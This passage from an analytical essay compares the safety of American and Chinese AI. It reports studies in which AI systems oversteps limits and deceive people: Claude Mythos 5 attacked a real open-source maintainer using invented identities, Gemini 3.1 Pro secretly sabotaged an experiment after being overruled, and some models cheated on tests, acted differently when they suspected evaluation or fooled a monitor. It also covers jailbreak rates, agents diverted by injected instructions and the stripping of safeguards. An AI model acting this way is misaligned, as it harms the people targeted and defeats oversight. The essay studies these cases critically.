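Either of the first two results would be evidence against bias, provided the study was large enough to rule out a sizeable effect. If officials' estimates typically vary by about 25 points, the study would need about 430 officials in each of the four groups, or 1,720 in all, slightly fewer than Friedman surveyed. If it then found a 1-point difference between the labels, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so a bias of 5 points or more would be very unlikely. A smaller bias would seldom change a decision such as whether to race, which depended on a difference of 33 points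 in the earlier calculation.

Friedman found a tendency to agree with whatever is asked, but this would raise the estimates under both labels and so shouldn't distort the comparison. The third result would be harder to interpret, and testing officials from other countries could help. If Indian officials read the same full description and raised their estimate by 2 points for the Chinese label while Americans raised theirs by 14, it would be hard to argue that the Americans were just using common knowledge about China. Chinese officials would be the best comparison, but researchers would struggle to get access to them.

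Even if a study clearly showed that officials judge a complete, trustworthy file fairly, they might still be biased in practice, when they have no such file and must decide which reports to read and which to believe. For example, they might dismiss a reassuring test because a Chinese laboratory had run it. A follow-up could test for this by keeping the system's label fixed and changing only the laboratory's nationality.

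### Whether language models favour their home countries

Officials may ask a chatbot for a second opinion, but the chatbot could have national leanings too. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The models were DeepSeek, the American models GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and one from the French company Mistral.

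DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other three models did, especially when the researchers asked in simplified Chinese. Yet it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral's model rated Macron no more favourably than the others did. Both American models rated Trump negatively but Joe Biden favourably.

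Chang and colleagues suggest that models mostly inherit the views in their training data, and nearly half of DeepSeek's documents were in English. But some of the slant may be deliberate. DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning about Xi routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which never came up in the final answer. GPT and DeepSeek were also more likely to agree with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated highly.

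These models are well out of date, and opinions about presidents are a poor guide to what a model would say about the safety of American or Chinese AI. A study could test this directly by asking current models from both countries to assess the same system under each label, in English and in Chinese. This would be worth doing because the Americans who debated with "ZhengheAI" trusted its motives less, but it still persuaded them.

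## How American and Chinese AI compare on safety tests and outside checks

The Americans who debated with "ZhengheAI" judged its motives from little more than its name. Researchers who test real Chinese models have better evidence, and mostly report that these models are easier to misuse than American ones. If they are right, an American who distrusts Chinese AI may just be well informed. But the tests cover only part of what people mean by safe AI, and American companies and institutions have also had serious failures.

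### Refusing harmful requests

In its case for an American lead, Anthropic cites a comparison by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers used a common method of getting around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also gave AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models.

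A gap of 86 points is too large to be due to chance. But CAISI compared DeepSeek with two American companies, not China with the United States, and models from xAI or Meta might have done worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The DeepSeek model is also more than a year old.

CAISI isn't a neutral judge either. President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes it as central to securing American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency with this job could report every result honestly and still choose tests on which American models do well.

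Later tests by other groups are consistent with these results. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98 to 100 percent of the time. These figures cover only DeepSeek, so they show that its safeguards are weak but not how much weaker they are than American ones.

An April 2026 study compared Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with American models. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a newsletter's summary of the study, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic adds that the model failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. The researchers came from nine institutions, including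 Imperial College London, Brown University and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is linked to Moonshot's competitor Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, comes closest to being an outside judge of American and Chinese AI. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from helping with hacking. But Britain is an American ally and UK AISI worked jointly with CAISI, so this is not independent confirmation. An evaluation of several companies from each country by a government such as Singapore's or Brazil's would be more convincing.

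Even so, tester bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the results come from several groups and concern two Chinese companies. Americans have good grounds to believe that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models are easier for criminals to misuse than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Misuse by criminals and misuse by governments

Refusal tests measure how easily a user can get a model to help with something harmful. The asymmetric AI belief is mostly about governments, and a government that commands an AI system can have it trained to obey, so it doesn't have to trick it. The 94 percent and 8 percent figures are therefore almost no evidence of whether China's rulers would use AI for conquest or what an American president would do.

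Criminals can use models from either country, so an American can use a Chinese model to attack other Americans. A criminal who can choose between ten models needs only one that will help, so strong safeguards on the other nine do little good unless those nine models are much more capable than the tenth.

The best American models are currently more capable than Chinese ones, at least at hacking. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. American models are harder for criminals to use, but their greater capability makes them more dangerous once the safeguards fail. Even a compliance rate of 8 percent could matter to someone persistent. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of working, a person would have a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten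 attempts.

Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model is also cheap. One tester spent under $500 on computing and about ten hours reducing Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100 percent to 5 percent without damaging its abilities. Some American models are also free to download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was in CAISI's comparison.

### Harm that nobody asked for

To learn about accident risk, researchers have to see what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. The evidence on this is thinner and much less favourable to American AI. The study of Kimi K2.5 found that it showed more misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its makers did not intend, than the American models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern.

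Researchers placed 12 models in a simulated AI company whose managers had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in more than half of its 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models, including DeepSeek V4, never did. Models from both countries often interfered openly.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, because they developed the scenario by trying versions of it on particular models, including Gemini. The sample is also small. A model that secretly interfered 10 percent of the time would have a 12 percent chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Google. But if American AI were generally much easier to control than Chinese AI, it would be odd for the worst result to come from Google and for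 DeepSeek to look no worse than most American models.

In a separate analysis, UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It thinks the details of how a company trains its models matter a great deal. If so, accident risk may differ more between companies in the same country than between the two countries.

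### What companies publish

By Anthropic's 2025 count, three of 13 Chinese companies published safety tests. The count measures openness, which may be a clue to how careful a company is, but a company could test thoroughly and keep the results secret, or publish a long report on a dangerous system.

Some American companies publish a great deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden faults, but also considers how catastrophic such faults would be and calls it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would reduce the harm. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved, along with a framework for future disclosures.

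These companies still choose most of the safety information that outsiders see. According to an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, developers measure safety in private, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results.

Openness also distorts the incident record. Suppose American and Chinese companies each have 20 serious incidents a year, but the Americans disclose ten and the Chinese one. Counting the reports would make American AI look ten times as dangerous. The many American incidents of 2026 are therefore good evidence that accident risk in the United States isn't low, but they can't show that it is higher than in China.

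### Claude Mythos 5 and the fake developers

The most alarming of those incidents happened in July 2026, when UK AISI had seven models try to break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers let the models use the internet and turned off the companies' filters against hacking to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

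In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. UK AISI was partly at fault, because in some runs its instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

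During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

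Järviniemi and colleagues saw Mythos 5 give many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly bad argument that the maintainer was real. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". A merely careless reasoner would sometimes err in the other direction. One could test an intelligence agency the same way, by checking whether its mistakes about foreign AI all support its government's policy.

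The problem appeared in more than one model. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 percent |
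| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 percent |

Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its score is also hard to interpret.

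All eight models in the study are American, so its results don't show whether Chinese models are safer. Because the challenges were simulated, researchers could also run them on Chinese models, but they would have to allow for differences in ability. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, not because it judged the attack to be wrong. A less capable Chinese model might therefore attack less often only because it got stuck earlier.

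### How Anthropic responded

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if Anthropic made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the attack immediately.

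Anthropic had been slower to see the problem in its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and described them as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct this severe. One kind of monitor would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real.

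The response to AI incidents supports the claim that open societies investigate accidents better. A convenient first explanation lasted about six weeks, while the Soviet Union took about five years to publish a full account of Chernobyl. UK AISI published its first report a week after it discovered an incident. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate its July incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters.

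Prevention was much weaker. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these incidents was that the tests "weren't being monitored".

A British agency, UK AISI, noticed what Mythos 5 did, which no American election, court or regulator had uncovered. It could do so only because Anthropic had given it access, which is voluntary. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to UK AISI, which had never happened before. UK AISI included the model in its October study, when it was already in use.

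### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A company's own employees are often the first to notice a danger. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides that month. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

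Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. A company needs some confidentiality rules, because a careless disclosure could help thieves steal a dangerous model. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair without seeing what the researchers shared.

Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up. In the earlier four-step example, a warning prevented the accident 24 percent of the time. If the dismissals cut the chance that an employee speaks up from 70 to 50 percent, that figure falls to 17 percent. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

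This is a mixed result for democratic checks. The researchers could dispute OpenAI's account in the national press. Doing so would be far riskier for employees at a Chinese company if their government wanted the matter kept quiet. But publicity after a dismissal doesn't give the next employee much protection. A legal right to take safety concerns to an approved outside body, with clear rules on what employees could share, would help more.

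### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A lawsuit over the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude is the best recent test of misuse risk in the United States. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

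The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

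The government has a serious argument. An army can't safely depend on a tool whose maker might change how it works during a war, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives. A government can also refuse to rule out mass surveillance without planning it. But voters can't easily punish a government for surveillance they don't know about, so a supplier that refuses to take part may be one of the few parties able to object.

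Anthropic sued its own government and won in one court. A Chinese company that defied the People's Liberation Army would have little hope of doing the same. But both American cases concern the designation, and neither addresses whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic wins both, the government could buy from a more willing company. Only laws like those Amodei has proposed would limit what the government can do with AI from any supplier.

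A model's refusal to help with mass surveillance limits a government only if the government can't have the model retrained or replaced. China's government has less need than the American government to argue with its suppliers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. This shows that the military has access to Chinese companies' models, but not that China intends to attack anyone. The American government also wants to use AI for military purposes.

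### The evidence on each claim

| Claim | Best evidence | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk at home is low | Mythos 5 attacked real people's software, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of eight American models sometimes attempted similar attacks in simulations | Strong evidence against complacency, but from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't give the chance of a catastrophe |
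| Accident risk abroad is high | Kimi K2.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than American models, but in the scenario that Lynch and colleagues used, an American model did worst | Some reason for concern about Chinese AI, but too little to say that it is harder to control than American AI |
| Misuse risk at home is low | Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, with one ruling for it and one against | The government faces some resistance, but neither ruling limits what it may do with AI |
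| Misuse risk abroad is high | China's government uses AI for repression in Xinjiang, and its military buys DeepSeek's models | Strong evidence about repression within China, weaker evidence about what China would do to other countries |
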